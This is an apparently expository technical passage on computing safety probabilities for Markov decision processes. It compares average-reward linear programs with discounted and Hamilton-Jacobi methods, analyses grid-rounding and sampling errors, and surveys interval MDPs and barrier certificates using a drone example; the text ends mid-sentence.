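Earlier theorems excluded such functions with a condition on how h behaves in the limit, which cannot be checked state by state. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues replaced it with conditions on single transitions, using several auxiliary functions. Their certificates are valid for every chain with countably many states. They also proved that a certificate exists for every true bound, provided that every state can reach every other and that both the average return time to each state and the average absolute cost are finite. In a control loop that loses 30% of its measurements in transmission, their certified lower bound matched the true average cost of 0.0897 to three digits, and their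 upper bound was about 3.2 times the true cost.

These certificates do not help much with safety, because they give one number ρ that holds from all starting states. A crashed drone earns nothing, so the best lower bound on the average reward that holds everywhere is 0, and because of the dock the best upper bound is 1. The guarantee that a certificate exists does not apply either, since a crashed drone can't reach any other state. The function f avoids both problems because it has a separate value for each state. It also needs no growth condition when there are infinitely many states, because its values never exceed 1.

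### The size of the program

The program has two variables per state and two constraints per pair of state and action. Omidi and colleagues tested their method on two systems, a double integrator (a mass that a force pushes back and forth along a line) and a pendulum. For the double integrator, a grid of 161 positions and 161 velocities gives 25,921 states. With 81 actions, the program has 51,842 variables and about 4.2 million constraints. For the pendulum, a grid of 201 angles and 201 velocities gives 40,401 states, and the program has about 6.5 million constraints.

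Each constraint has few terms, which makes the linear program easier to solve. The noise changes the double integrator's velocity by at most 0.1 per step in either direction and the grid points are 0.0625 apart, so each action leads to at most five next states. The main obstacle is the number of states. A system with four state variables and 161 grid points for each would have 672 million states and, with 81 actions, about 109 billion constraints.

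Probabilistic model checking, the field to which Storm belongs, offers a way to shrink the program. First find the fully safe set with the graph search described earlier, which needs no probabilities. Then set V to 1 on this set and to 0 outside C, and solve for the remaining states only:

$$\min \sum_s V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

for every remaining state s and action a. The program no longer needs h. Its job was to force g up to 1 where the system can stay in C forever, and the graph search has already done that.

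For the drone, this leaves two variables and three constraints. For the double integrator, only 10,379 of the 25,921 grid points lie in C, so the program has at most about 841,000 constraints, a fifth of the original number, even before removing the fully safe states.

The smaller problem also suits **policy iteration**, which evaluates a policy exactly, switches to better actions where they exist, and repeats. A drone that always inspects has safety probability 0 at the site and at the edge. Returning would give 0.9, so the drone switches. The new policy gives 45/46 and 18/23, respectively, and the method stops because no switch improves on it. Chatterjee and colleagues found policy iteration with exact arithmetic to be the most efficient exact method in practice. Neither it nor interval iteration was better on all benchmarks, and each solved many problems that the other could not.

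Linear programming extends easily to several avoidance requirements at once, for example a limit on the probability of a crash and another on the probability of ever reaching the edge. Nested requirements, where one requirement is part of another, are harder. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, give an example in which, with probability at least 7/12, the system must always remain in states from which it avoids failure with probability at least 7/12. One action avoids failure with probability 3/4 but keeps only half of all runs in such states. Another avoids failure with probability 2/3 and keeps two thirds of the runs there, so a policy can meet the requirement even though the safest policy violates it. For a class of such nested requirements, they propose a form of value iteration that starts from the states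 where the requirement holds with certainty and raises lower bounds from there.

### Solvers for multichain average rewards

An iterative method can also replace the linear program while keeping the average-reward formulation, and it needs to store only the transition table and a few numbers per state. However, *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that without discounting, the update may not bring different starting values closer together. Zurek and Chen add that in a multichain model the method has to solve two problems, steering towards the best region and doing well once there.

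The algorithm has two phases of n steps each. The first runs ordinary value iteration on the total reward and divides the total by n to estimate the gain. The second subtracts this estimate at each step and averages each update with the values the phase started from, a technique called Halpern iteration. The second phase must start from the result of the first because those values still steer the policy towards the states with the highest gain. A small error in the bias equation alone would not guarantee a good policy.

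Zurek and Chen compare the new algorithm with two earlier methods. The guarantee for one takes effect only after enough steps to identify every action that lowers the gain. The other, from their own earlier work, has a guarantee that applies almost from the start, but its error shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The new algorithm's guarantee holds from the first step, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with a constant that depends on how long any policy can keep taking actions that lower the gain. For the drone, that time is 1,001 steps on average, one to leave the dock and 1,000 inspections.

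A second, tighter guarantee holds once n is large enough. For the drone, this happens at about 45,000 steps per phase, and from then on the policy loses at most 0.003 in safety. These are worst-case figures, and plain value iteration finds the drone's best policy after 22 sweeps. But the user cannot tell from those sweeps that the policy has stopped changing for good, so it is still worth evaluating the result exactly, which takes little computation.

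## Averaging compared with discounting

Most MDP algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards rather than the long-run average. The reward at step k is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Discounting simplifies the computation, but it can change which policy is best.

Let the reward again be 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, with absorbing states outside C. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives a score between 0 and 1:

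$$D^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P_s^{\pi}[s_j \in C \text{ for all } j \le k]$$

The highest score that any policy achieves, D(s), is 0 outside C and satisfies, for every s in C,

$$D(s) = 1 - \gamma + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, D(s')$$

### What discounting makes easier

Suppose two guesses for D differ by at most 0.5 in every state. After one sweep of the recursion they differ by at most 0.5γ, because averaging and maximising cannot increase a difference and multiplying by γ shrinks it. An update with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting point. At γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps reduce any starting error a thousandfold.

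The recursion for V is not a contraction, since V and V/2 both solve it and no number of sweeps brings them closer.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out that the average reward can also jump when the policy changes slightly. Suppose the drone always returns from the site, but leaves its dock with probability ε at each step. For every positive ε it eventually crashes, so its gain is 0, but at ε = 0 its gain is 1 if it starts at the dock. The discounted score has no such jump, which helps algorithms that improve a policy in small steps.

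### Why the discounted optimum can be unsafe

Take γ = 0.9 and let the drone start at the site. If it always inspects, it is still in C at step k with probability $0.999^k$, so its score is a geometric series:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (0.999\gamma)^k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-0.999\gamma} = \frac{0.1}{0.1009} \approx 0.991$$

If it returns and then stays at the dock, the dock scores 1. Let x be the score at the site and e the score at the edge. Then

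$$x = 0.1 + 0.9\,(0.9 + 0.1e), \qquad e = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8x$$

Substituting e gives x = 0.919 + 0.0648x, so x = 0.919/0.9352, or about 0.983. The optimal policy under discounting is therefore to inspect forever, and a drone that does so is certain to crash eventually.

The score is the probability that the drone is still in C at a random time, where step k has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. At γ = 0.9 this time is nine steps on average, and a drone that survives about 1,000 inspections on average will very probably survive nine.

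For general γ, the score of returning is $(1 - 0.1\gamma^2)/(1 - 0.08\gamma^2)$. Setting it equal to the score of inspecting leads to

$$19.9\gamma^2 - 20\gamma + 1 = 0$$

The solutions are about 0.053 and 0.952. Returning is better above 0.952 and also below 0.053, where almost nothing beyond the next step counts and returning cannot cause a crash within one step.

| γ | Inspect forever | Return and stay at the dock |
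|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9990 | 0.9949 |
| 0.9 | 0.9911 | 0.9827 |
| 0.95 | 0.9814 | 0.9805 |
| 0.96 | 0.9766 | 0.9801 |
| 0.99 | 0.9099 | 0.9787 |
| 0.999 | 0.5003 | 0.9783 |
| Safety probability | 0 | 0.9783 |

At γ = 0.952 the random time averages about 20 steps, close to the 23-step deadline at which returning first became the safer action.

The score also overstates safety. The probability of still being in C never increases with time, so its weighted average over all steps is at least its limit, and D(s) is never below V(s). At γ = 0.9 the edge scores 0.814, but no policy can keep the drone safe from there with probability above 0.783. A designer who required α = 0.8 and read the score as a safety probability would wrongly accept the edge.

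### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Every finite MDP has a threshold below 1, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that is optimal with discounting also maximises the average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik proved this by treating the discounted value as a function of γ. For a fixed policy, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values can change sign only finitely often. A finite model has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so there is a last change of sign, after which the ranking of policies stays the same up to 1. For the drone, the last change is at the larger root of the polynomial above, so its Blackwell discount factor is about 0.952.

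They also derived an upper bound on the threshold for any model whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The bound comes from a known minimum distance between the roots of a polynomial, and it holds regardless of which states can reach which others. A designer who knows the model can therefore choose a discount factor that is certain to be large enough.

If each inspection causes a crash with a small probability p, returning is the better choice only when the discount factor γ is above roughly 1 − 45p. The smaller the risk, the closer this threshold is to 1, and for a risk of one in a million it is 0.999955. At γ = 0.99996, reducing a starting error a thousandfold takes about 173,000 sweeps, compared with 66 at γ = 0.9.

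Learning from experience makes this harder, because the threshold depends on probabilities the learner does not know. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give this as one reason to avoid discounting in tasks without a natural end. They add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1.

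When the model is known, discounting remains a reasonable way to find a candidate policy. At γ = 0.99 it finds the drone's safest policy, with a discounted score of 0.9787. Evaluating that policy exactly then gives its true safety probability, 0.9783.

### The minimum discounted reward method

Omidi and colleagues compare their average-reward method with a different use of discounting, the one in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018). The 2018 method uses no probabilities and takes the worst-case approach described earlier. It gives the adversary a slight advantage by letting it react instantly to the controller's current action.

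The method starts from the **signed distance** ℓ(x) from state x to the boundary of C, which is positive inside C and negative outside, and limits it to the range from −L to L. For each run, it records the lowest value of ℓ. If this minimum is positive, the system never left C, and the size of the minimum shows how close the system came to leaving. The controller maximises this minimum and the adversary minimises it. The worst-case safe set contains the states where the result is positive.

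On a grid, value iteration without discounting can compute this result, but the update is not a contraction. Every constant function below −L solves the equation, so the iteration has to start from ℓ.

Akametalu and colleagues therefore added a discount rate λ and replaced the minimum with

$$Z = L + \inf_{t \ge 0}\, \big(\ell(x_t) - L\big)\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

The formula subtracts L first because discounting shrinks numbers towards zero. If ℓ were discounted directly, a small positive distance far in the future would shrink, become the minimum and look like a near miss. Since ℓ − L is never positive, shrinking it towards zero always makes an event look less dangerous. With λ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary minimum.

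Let U(x) be the value of Z − L when both sides play optimally from x, and let h = ℓ − L. In continuous time, with dynamics f, U is the unique solution (in a generalised sense that allows for kinks) of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

$$0 = \min\Big\{ h(x) - U(x),\ \max_u \min_d \nabla U(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) - \lambda U(x) \Big\}$$

The first term is zero where the present moment is the worst of the run. Elsewhere the second term is zero, which means that U changes along the run only at the rate set by the discounting. The version for a grid with time step Δt is

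$$U(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{ h(x),\ \gamma \max_u \min_d U\big(x + \Delta t\, f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

The discounted update is a contraction, so it can begin from any starting point. In a test with λ = 0.1, Akametalu and colleagues started it from zero everywhere and came within 0.0003 of the solution computed from the usual starting point. The undiscounted update failed when started from zero. Starting from the solution on a coarser grid also saves time. On a grid of about 160 by 160 points, it cut the computation from 1.11 seconds to 0.24.

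However, the discount rate changes the safe set. Suppose L = 2 and a run leaves C once, by a distance of 0.1, at time t. Its value is $2 - 2.1e^{-\lambda t}$, which is positive when t exceeds about 0.049/λ. With λ = 0.1, the run counts as safe if it leaves C more than about half a second after the start. With λ = 0.01, it counts as safe only if it leaves after about five seconds.

The set of states with Z > 0 therefore contains every state that is safe in the worst case, and usually some that are not. This set can only grow as λ increases. To get a cautious set, Akametalu and colleagues require Z to exceed $L(1 - e^{-\lambda\tau})$, where τ is an upper bound on the time at which a run reaches its lowest value. With L = 2, λ = 0.1 and τ = 2, the requirement is Z > 0.36. No single threshold on Z gives exactly the set of states that are safe in the worst case.

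Even with λ = 0, the method differs from the average-reward method because it classifies states as safe or unsafe under the worst disturbance and gives no probability of staying safe for the unsafe ones.

### The double integrator and the pendulum

Omidi and colleagues tested both methods on the double integrator and the inverted pendulum. Both systems use time steps of 0.1, 81 possible actions and normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, clamped to a fixed range. The other settings were:

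| | Double integrator | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| State | position, velocity | angle, angular velocity |
| Region covered by the grid | −1 to 5, −5 to 5 | −0.5 to 0.5, −1 to 1 |
| Constraint set C | 0 to 4, −3 to 3 | −0.3 to 0.3, −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Control range | −2 to 2 | −3 to 3 |
| Noise range | −1 to 1 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Grid | 161 × 161 | 201 × 201 |

The double integrator has the same grid, constraint set and control range as the noise-free version in the 2018 paper by Akametalu and colleagues, but with noise added as a random acceleration. To build the transition table, Omidi and colleagues simulated 100 disturbances for each state-action pair and assigned each result to the nearest grid point. They wrote the programs in Julia and used value iteration for the minimum discounted reward method.

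The paper first compares the two methods' safe-set boundaries. The discounted method's boundary moved as λ changed. The average-reward method's boundary agreed with the discounted result at λ = 0, which the paper treats as the analytical solution.

The theory predicts this agreement, since the fully safe set and the worst-case safe set are the same when both use the same possible disturbances. The agreement is good evidence that the linear program and its implementation are correct at α = 1, but it does not test the safety probabilities between 0 and 1, which are the main advantage of the new method. Simulating many runs under the computed policy and counting violations would test them, but the paper reports no such simulation.

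In the paper, the α-safe set for the double integrator grows only slightly as α falls. For the pendulum, it approaches twice the size of the fully safe set as α falls towards 0.4.

A rough calculation explains the small growth for the double integrator. The controller can brake with an acceleration of 2, but the worst noise cancels half of it. Over many steps the noise mostly averages out, so the effective braking is close to 2. In the plane of position and velocity, C has an area of 24. If we ignore the time steps, the region from which the controller can stop before the end of the line has an area of about 15 with a braking acceleration of 1, and about 19.5 with 2. The α-safe set for a moderate α should therefore be about 1.3 times as large as the fully safe set.

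The pendulum's figure is harder to explain. An α-safe set never extends beyond C, so a growth factor of 2 means the fully safe set covers at most half of C. For a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m, like the one in the group's 2026 paper, the motor can hold a lean of up to about 0.23 radians against the worst noise. The fully safe set then covers about 70% of C under a linear approximation, so it can grow by a factor of at most about 1.4.

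The 2025 paper does not state the mass or length, but a pendulum of 2 kg and 1 m would fit the reported figure. Its motor could produce an angular acceleration of only 1.5, and the worst noise would cancel half of that. The region where the motor can hold the pendulum would then be about twice as large when the noise averages out as it is against the worst noise. If this is right, the gain is large because the motor is weak, and a designer with a stronger motor can expect to gain less from lowering α.

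### Is the linear program faster?

Omidi and colleagues also measured how computing time grows with the number of grid points. It grew much more slowly for the linear program than for value iteration, and they conclude that their approach is significantly faster than the value iteration typically used with discounting.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the two programs solved different equations. The linear program computed probabilities from the transition table, while value iteration computed a worst-case distance. The runtimes therefore reflect both the algorithm and the problem.

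The natural comparison would have been value iteration on the recursion for V, started from 1 on C, which needs no discount factor and uses the same transition table, but they did not try it. For the double integrator, a sweep over C takes at most about 4.2 million multiplications, so a thousand sweeps should take seconds on a modern computer. It is a serious alternative, although very small risks and the lack of a reliable stopping rule would still cause trouble, as they did for the drone.

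The experiments show that discounting distorts the safe set, but the choice of λ hardly affected the runtime of value iteration in these tests. The contraction argument gives a worst-case bound on the runtime that grows markedly as λ approaches zero, but on these systems the computation seems to finish long before reaching that bound.

Akametalu and colleagues timed value iteration for the noise-free double integrator on a 2016 laptop. On the 161 × 161 grid, it took 8.8 seconds with 50 actions and 37 seconds with 250, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions. They also tested the coarse-grid start described above. The 2025 paper does not mention using such a start, though one could have narrowed the gap.

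### Which requirements can be turned into rewards

A more general question is which requirements on a run can be replaced by rewards. Computer scientists have studied this for ω-regular requirements, a broad class of conditions on infinite runs that a machine with finite memory can check. Examples are "never crash", "reach the site" and "inspect infinitely often".

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, look for ways to translate a requirement into rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. The designer chooses the rewards knowing only the states, the actions and the requirement. Every policy that maximises the rewards must also maximise the probability of meeting the requirement, whatever the transition probabilities are.

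They proved that no such translation into discounted rewards exists for reaching a goal, even if the rewards may depend on the whole history. In the proof, a controller chooses between a quick route and a slow one. If the quick route always succeeds and the slow one never does, the rewards must favour the quick route by some margin. A slight change in the probabilities can make the quick route sometimes fail and the slow route always reach the goal, but only after a very long time. The slow route is then better, but discounting makes its late success nearly worthless, so the rewards still favour the quick route.

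The same argument applies to safety, as the drone example shows. For any fixed γ of 0.9 or more, inspecting forever has the higher discounted score if the risk per inspection is below about (1 − γ)/45. So any γ a designer chooses before knowing the risk may be too low. This is consistent with Grand-Clément and Petrik's result, because their bound on γ depends on the probabilities.

Average rewards can express both reaching a goal and staying safe. Alur and colleagues give a reward rule with two memory states. For safety, the reward is 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on, so the average reward equals the probability of staying safe under every policy in every MDP. The 2025 paper uses the same reduction with absorbing states instead of a memory bit, but does not cite this work, which appeared four years earlier.

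Some other requirements are harder to express, such as that the drone must inspect infinitely often. A policy that inspects once every million steps meets this requirement, but its long-run average reward is almost the same as that of a policy that never inspects. Alur and colleagues used this idea to prove that no single reward rule based only on whether an inspection is happening works for all MDPs. They left open whether a rule that can also depend on the particular states and actions could work.

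*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that every ω-regular requirement can be translated into average rewards if the reward rule can use finite memory. The rule records which transitions have occurred. It uses this record to identify groups of states in which the system can meet the requirement forever by repeating certain actions, and it gives a reward of 1 per step while the system does so.

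In general, a controller needs memory. The paper's example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that never visits ends up driving the same loop as one that has already visited, so a rule without memory gives both the same average. The general rule needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A rule for staying safe needs only one bit of memory, or none if the unsafe states are absorbing.

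The same paper also gives a way to learn an optimal policy for average rewards when the probabilities are unknown. In round k, the algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, to a higher accuracy each round. With probability 1, its policy is optimal from some round onwards. For the drone, this happens after about 24 rounds if the learning succeeds in each. With an inspection risk of one in a million, it would take more than 22,000. The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that round. No better guarantee is possible in general, because Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for safety after a number of mistakes that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy.

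Kazemi and colleagues restrict the problem so that a standard average-reward learning algorithm converges. They assume that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, and they consider only requirements that no finite stretch of a run can violate, such as inspecting infinitely often. The learner receives a reward of 1 each time it makes progress on the requirement and a penalty each time it resets its memory of that progress. In their tests, this worked better than discounting when the system ran without restarts.

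The restriction excludes "never crash", which a single step can violate permanently. The assumption about reachable states also fails for the drone, because it cannot reach any other state from the crash state.

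## From the grid model to the physical system

The theorem linking the optimal gain to the highest safety probability holds for an MDP with finitely many states. A pendulum has infinitely many, so Omidi and colleagues solved a grid model of it, and the safety probabilities in the 2025 paper are for that model. Applying them to the physical pendulum requires a rule for states between the grid points, and the obvious choice is to use the action of the nearest point. It also requires a bound, which the 2025 paper does not give, on how much less safe the pendulum can be under this rule than the model is.

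### Rounding to the nearest grid point

The transition table rounds each of the 100 simulated results per state and action to the nearest grid point. For the double integrator, neighbouring positions on the grid are 0.0375 apart. In one time step of 0.1, a mass with velocity v moves by 0.1v. If its speed is below 0.1875, it moves less than half the distance between grid points, and rounding returns it to its starting position. Simulating 100 disturbances does not prevent this, because the noise acts only on the velocity, so the position changes by 0.1v every time.

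| Velocity | True movement per step | Movement in the model | Velocity that would produce the model's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |

The errors can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel when the mass passes through many speeds, but not when it moves slowly near a limit.

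In the model, the safety probability is 1 at the grid point with position 3.9875, the last one inside C, and velocity 0.125 towards the limit at 4. The controller can cancel the velocity at every step. The noise then adds a velocity of at most 0.1, which the grid rounds to 0.125, and the mass never moves in the model.

The real mass is at exactly 4 after one step. If the controller brakes as hard as it can, the velocity is then 0.125 − 0.2 + 0.1d, where d is the disturbance. With a probability of about 23%, d is above 0.75, so the velocity is positive and the mass leaves C on the next step. Starting from this state, no controller can keep the real mass safe with a probability of more than about 77%.

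A shorter time step makes the problem worse. In the model, the mass does not move at speeds below the grid spacing divided by twice the time step, so with steps of 0.05 it would stay in place at speeds up to 0.375. One fix is to refine the position grid along with the time step. Another is to divide the probability between the two nearest grid points so that the average movement is right, but this adds randomness that the real system does not have. At velocity 0.125, the mass would then move to the next point with probability 1/3.

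### What 100 samples miss

A frequency measured from 100 samples is a multiple of 0.01, so a risk far below 1% usually shows up as zero. In the earlier example of a number that must stay between −1 and 1 under bell-curve noise without a cut-off, the best controller has an exit risk of 0.0063% per step, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero. But the probability that 100 samples contain no exit is $0.999937^{100}$, or 99.4%.

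Optimising over actions makes this worse, because it favours actions whose samples happened to contain few or no exits. Suppose the grid has 100 states and two actions in each. One action aims for 0 and the other for 0.1, which has a slightly higher exit risk of 0.016%. If every state has at least one action without a sampled exit, the model gives a safety probability of 1 everywhere, although the true value is 0. A given state lacks such an action with a probability of about one in 10,000, so this error occurs in about 99% of cases.

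The 2025 experiments largely avoid this problem because their noise is clamped. Clamping moves every disturbance above 1 to exactly 1, so about 16% of the double integrator's disturbances sit at each extreme. A set of 100 samples misses one of the extremes with a probability of about six in 100 million. Across all 841,000 state-action pairs in C, the probability that at least one set misses an extreme is about 5%. The samples therefore include the worst case almost everywhere, which helps explain why the fully safe set matched the worst-case one. Rounding is a larger concern.

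### Error bounds for smooth noise

One remedy is to bound the difference between the model and the real system. The standard bounds require a transition density t(y | x, a), the probability per unit of volume that action a takes the system from x to y. The density must change only gradually with x:

$$|t(y \mid x, a) - t(y \mid x', a)| \le L\, \|x - x'\|$$

The constant L is a Lipschitz constant. Now divide the safe region into cells and treat all the states in a cell as if they were one representative state. If Δ is the largest distance between two points of a cell, each step changes the probability of staying safe by at most L × vol(C) × Δ, where vol(C) is the volume of the safe region. For equal cells, Schmid and colleagues prove that a policy with safety probability α in the grid model satisfies

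$$P[\text{safe for } N \text{ steps}] \;\ge\; \alpha - N L\, \mathrm{vol}(C)\, \Delta$$

on the real system. To guarantee α, the designer solves the grid model with α plus the correction. The bound of Gao and colleagues has the same form with an extra factor of 4, and it also covers a grid over the actions.

These bounds are correct but very loose. In Schmid and colleagues' example, a vehicle moves through a 10 × 10 area for 15 steps, with cells 0.2 wide and noise of variance 0.025 in each direction. For this noise L is about 24, and the correction is 15 × 24 × 100 × 0.28, or about 10,000. It would have to be well below 1 to be useful, and reducing it to 0.01 would take cells a million times narrower. The safety figures in their paper come from 1,000 simulated runs of each policy, not from the bound.

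Gao and colleagues leave the correction out of one example, saying that L is small. But the noise in that example has a standard deviation of 1/30 in two dimensions, so its density is steep and L is about 5,000. Over five steps, their bound falls below 1 only for cells smaller than about 0.00001.

The double integrator does not meet the condition. Its current state determines its next position exactly, so the next state has no density over the plane.

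Over unlimited time the correction is infinite. Gao and colleagues therefore start from the worst-case safe set described earlier, here called $Q_f$. If some action takes the system from x into $Q_f$ with probability at least α, then x has a safety probability of at least α over unlimited time. The same reasoning works for several steps:

$$V(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, P_x^{\pi}[\text{the system enters } Q_f \text{ within } N \text{ steps without leaving } C]$$

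The right side involves only N steps, so a finite error bound applies to it. In a finite model, the right side is the value that the lower run of interval iteration reaches after N sweeps.

### Interval MDPs

The uncertainty can also go into the model itself. In an interval MDP, each transition probability is a range. For a cell s and an action a, the possible distributions over the next cell are

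$$\Gamma(s,a) = \Big\{ p \;:\; \underline{P}(s,a,s') \le p(s') \le \overline{P}(s,a,s') \text{ for all } s',\ \sum_{s'} p(s') = 1 \Big\}$$

The model is sound if, for every state x in cell s, the true probabilities of landing in each cell form a member of Γ(s, a). The controller then plays against an opponent, usually called nature, who picks the worst member:

$$W(s) = \max_a\, \min_{p \in \Gamma(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, W(s') \quad \text{for } s \text{ in } C$$

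with W = 0 outside C. Nature may pick a different member at every step. This is necessary because the real probabilities depend on where in the cell the state lies, and that changes from step to step.

If the model is sound, the real system under the resulting policy satisfies

$$P_x^{\pi}[x_k \in C \text{ for all } k] \ge W(s) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } s$$

The proof is the same as the one showing that the drone's certificate f is valid. Every state takes the value of its cell. Under the policy, the expected value after one step is at least the current value, wherever in the cell the state lies. Because this inequality holds exactly at every step, no error accumulates, and the bound holds for unlimited time.

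Suppose the drone's designer knows only that returning from the site leads to the edge with probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and that recovery from the edge fails with probability between 0.15 and 0.25. In the worst case, both probabilities are at the upper ends of their ranges. Then W(site) = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.75 × W(site), which gives about 0.958, compared with 0.978 for the exact probabilities.

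The minimum is easy to compute by giving every next cell its lower-bound probability, then distributing the remaining probability from the lowest-value cell upward, without exceeding any cell's upper bound. But the linear program for the gain does not carry over, because it replaced each maximum over actions with one inequality per action, and a minimum inside the maximum cannot be replaced in the same way.

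*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways of solving the problem. The first is value iteration, which is slightly imprecise. The second is exact, and improves nature's choices step by step by solving a small linear program each time.

They also explain why ranges that include zero need special care over unlimited time. They call an interval MDP stable if every range has either an upper bound of zero or a lower bound above zero. Nature then cannot set the probability of any possible transition to zero, so questions about what happens with certainty have the same answers as in an ordinary MDP. If the range for getting from the site to the dock ran from 0 to 0.9, nature could set the probability to zero on every attempt. The drone would go back and forth between site and edge until it crashed, and W(site) would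 be zero.

### Computing the ranges when the noise is known

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, divide the possible disturbances into pieces c with known probabilities P(c). For each piece, they compute the set Reach(s, a, c) of all states that the system can reach from anywhere in cell s. The bounds are

$$\underline{P}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c\,:\,\text{Reach}(s,a,c)\, \subseteq\, s'} P(c), \qquad \overline{P}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c\,:\,\text{Reach}(s,a,c)\, \cap\, s' \ne \emptyset} P(c)$$

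The lower bound counts the pieces that certainly lead to s', and the upper bound counts those that may.

With these formulas, the position of the slow mass on the double integrator is no longer frozen. States in a cell with velocities around 0.125 move by 0.009 to 0.016 per step, so some reach the next position cell and others do not. The probability of changing position cells therefore ranges from 0 to 1. Nature can now move the mass by a whole cell at every step, which is three times too fast. This makes the model conservative and the safe set smaller.

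Part of this caution is avoidable. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, the noise sends the system to one of two particular cells with probability at least 1/5, but the separate ranges let nature avoid both. They propose a model in which each piece of noise keeps its exact probability and nature chooses only among the cells that this piece can reach:

$$W(s) = \max_a \sum_c P(c) \min_{s' \text{ touching Reach}(s,a,c)} W(s')$$

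For the same division of states and noise, the method's bounds are provably never looser than those of an interval MDP, and it needs no linear programming.

### Ranges from samples

If the designer has only samples, the ranges must also allow for sampling error. The basic tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability, computed from the number of times an event occurs. If an event never occurs in n samples, its probability is at most $1 - \beta^{1/n}$ with confidence 1 − β. After 100 samples without an exit, the designer can be 95% confident that the exit risk is at most 3% per step. With that bound, the probability of surviving 100 steps could still be as low as 5%.

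The 95% confidence must hold for all the ranges at once, so each range gets only a small share of β. With 100 cells, two actions and 100 possible next cells, there are 40,000 bounds, which raises the limit on the exit risk after 100 clean samples to 13%. After 25,000 clean samples it would be 0.054%. Adding samples lowers the limit far more than adding bounds raises it, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of bounds.

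Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, apply this to systems whose equation and noise are both unknown. They need a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Each sample records where one state of a cell went under one disturbance, and the constant limits how far away any other state of the cell could have ended up under the same disturbance. This gives a box around the observed result. For each cell of the grid, the number of boxes entirely inside it yields a lower bound, and the number that touch it yields an upper bound. The guarantee is

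$$P_{\text{data}}\big[\text{the model's probability} \le \text{the true probability, for every policy}\big] \ge 1 - \beta$$

Since it covers every policy at once, it also covers the one that the optimiser picked because its samples were lucky.

They tested the method on simulated systems that have to reach a target region. The unicycle, a vehicle that steers in the plane, also has to avoid an obstacle. The certified probabilities below hold with 95% confidence. The times cover building the model on a personal computer with 18 GB of memory, but not solving it.

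| System | State variables | Cells | Certified with 1,000 samples per cell and action | With 5,000 | With 25,000 | Time to build with 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 | 40,000 | 49% | 81% | 91% | 97 seconds |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 27% | 76% | 92% | 17 minutes |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 50% | 79% | 87% | 2.3 hours |

With nine actions, the largest model for the planar robot uses about 180 billion samples, which only a simulator can supply. A physical robot taking one step per second would need more than 5,000 years to collect them.

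Nazeri and colleagues proved that the probability this method certifies of always staying safe is zero from every state, for every controller and any amount of data. Samples can never rule out a transition, so every upper bound on a transition probability is above zero, and in the worst case some probability leaves C at every step. Nazeri and colleagues call these zero bounds artefacts of the abstraction and point out that known limits on the range of the noise would be enough to avoid them. Over a fixed number of steps, the certified probabilities are generally not trivial.

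### Certificates without a grid

A barrier certificate avoids the grid by using a single function for the whole continuous system. For a given policy, one looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside C, and satisfies

$$E[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x] \le B(x) \quad \text{wherever } B(x) < 1$$

A process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale. Doob's inequality, in the form that Tkachev and Abate use, then gives

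$$P_x[x_k \in C \text{ for all } k] \ge 1 - B(x)$$

The condition need not hold where B is 1 or more, because the bound does not depend on what happens after B reaches 1. The function 1 − B satisfies the same inequality as the drone's certificate f, so a barrier certificate is the continuous version of 1 − f. In the earlier system whose noise vanishes at zero, B was x².

Over N steps, B may rise by a constant c per step, and the bound becomes 1 − B(x) − cN. The system with constant bell-curve noise shows how this works. If the controller always aims for 0, the next state is the noise itself, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Let B(x) = x¹⁶, which is at least 1 outside the interval from −1 to 1. Its expected next value is

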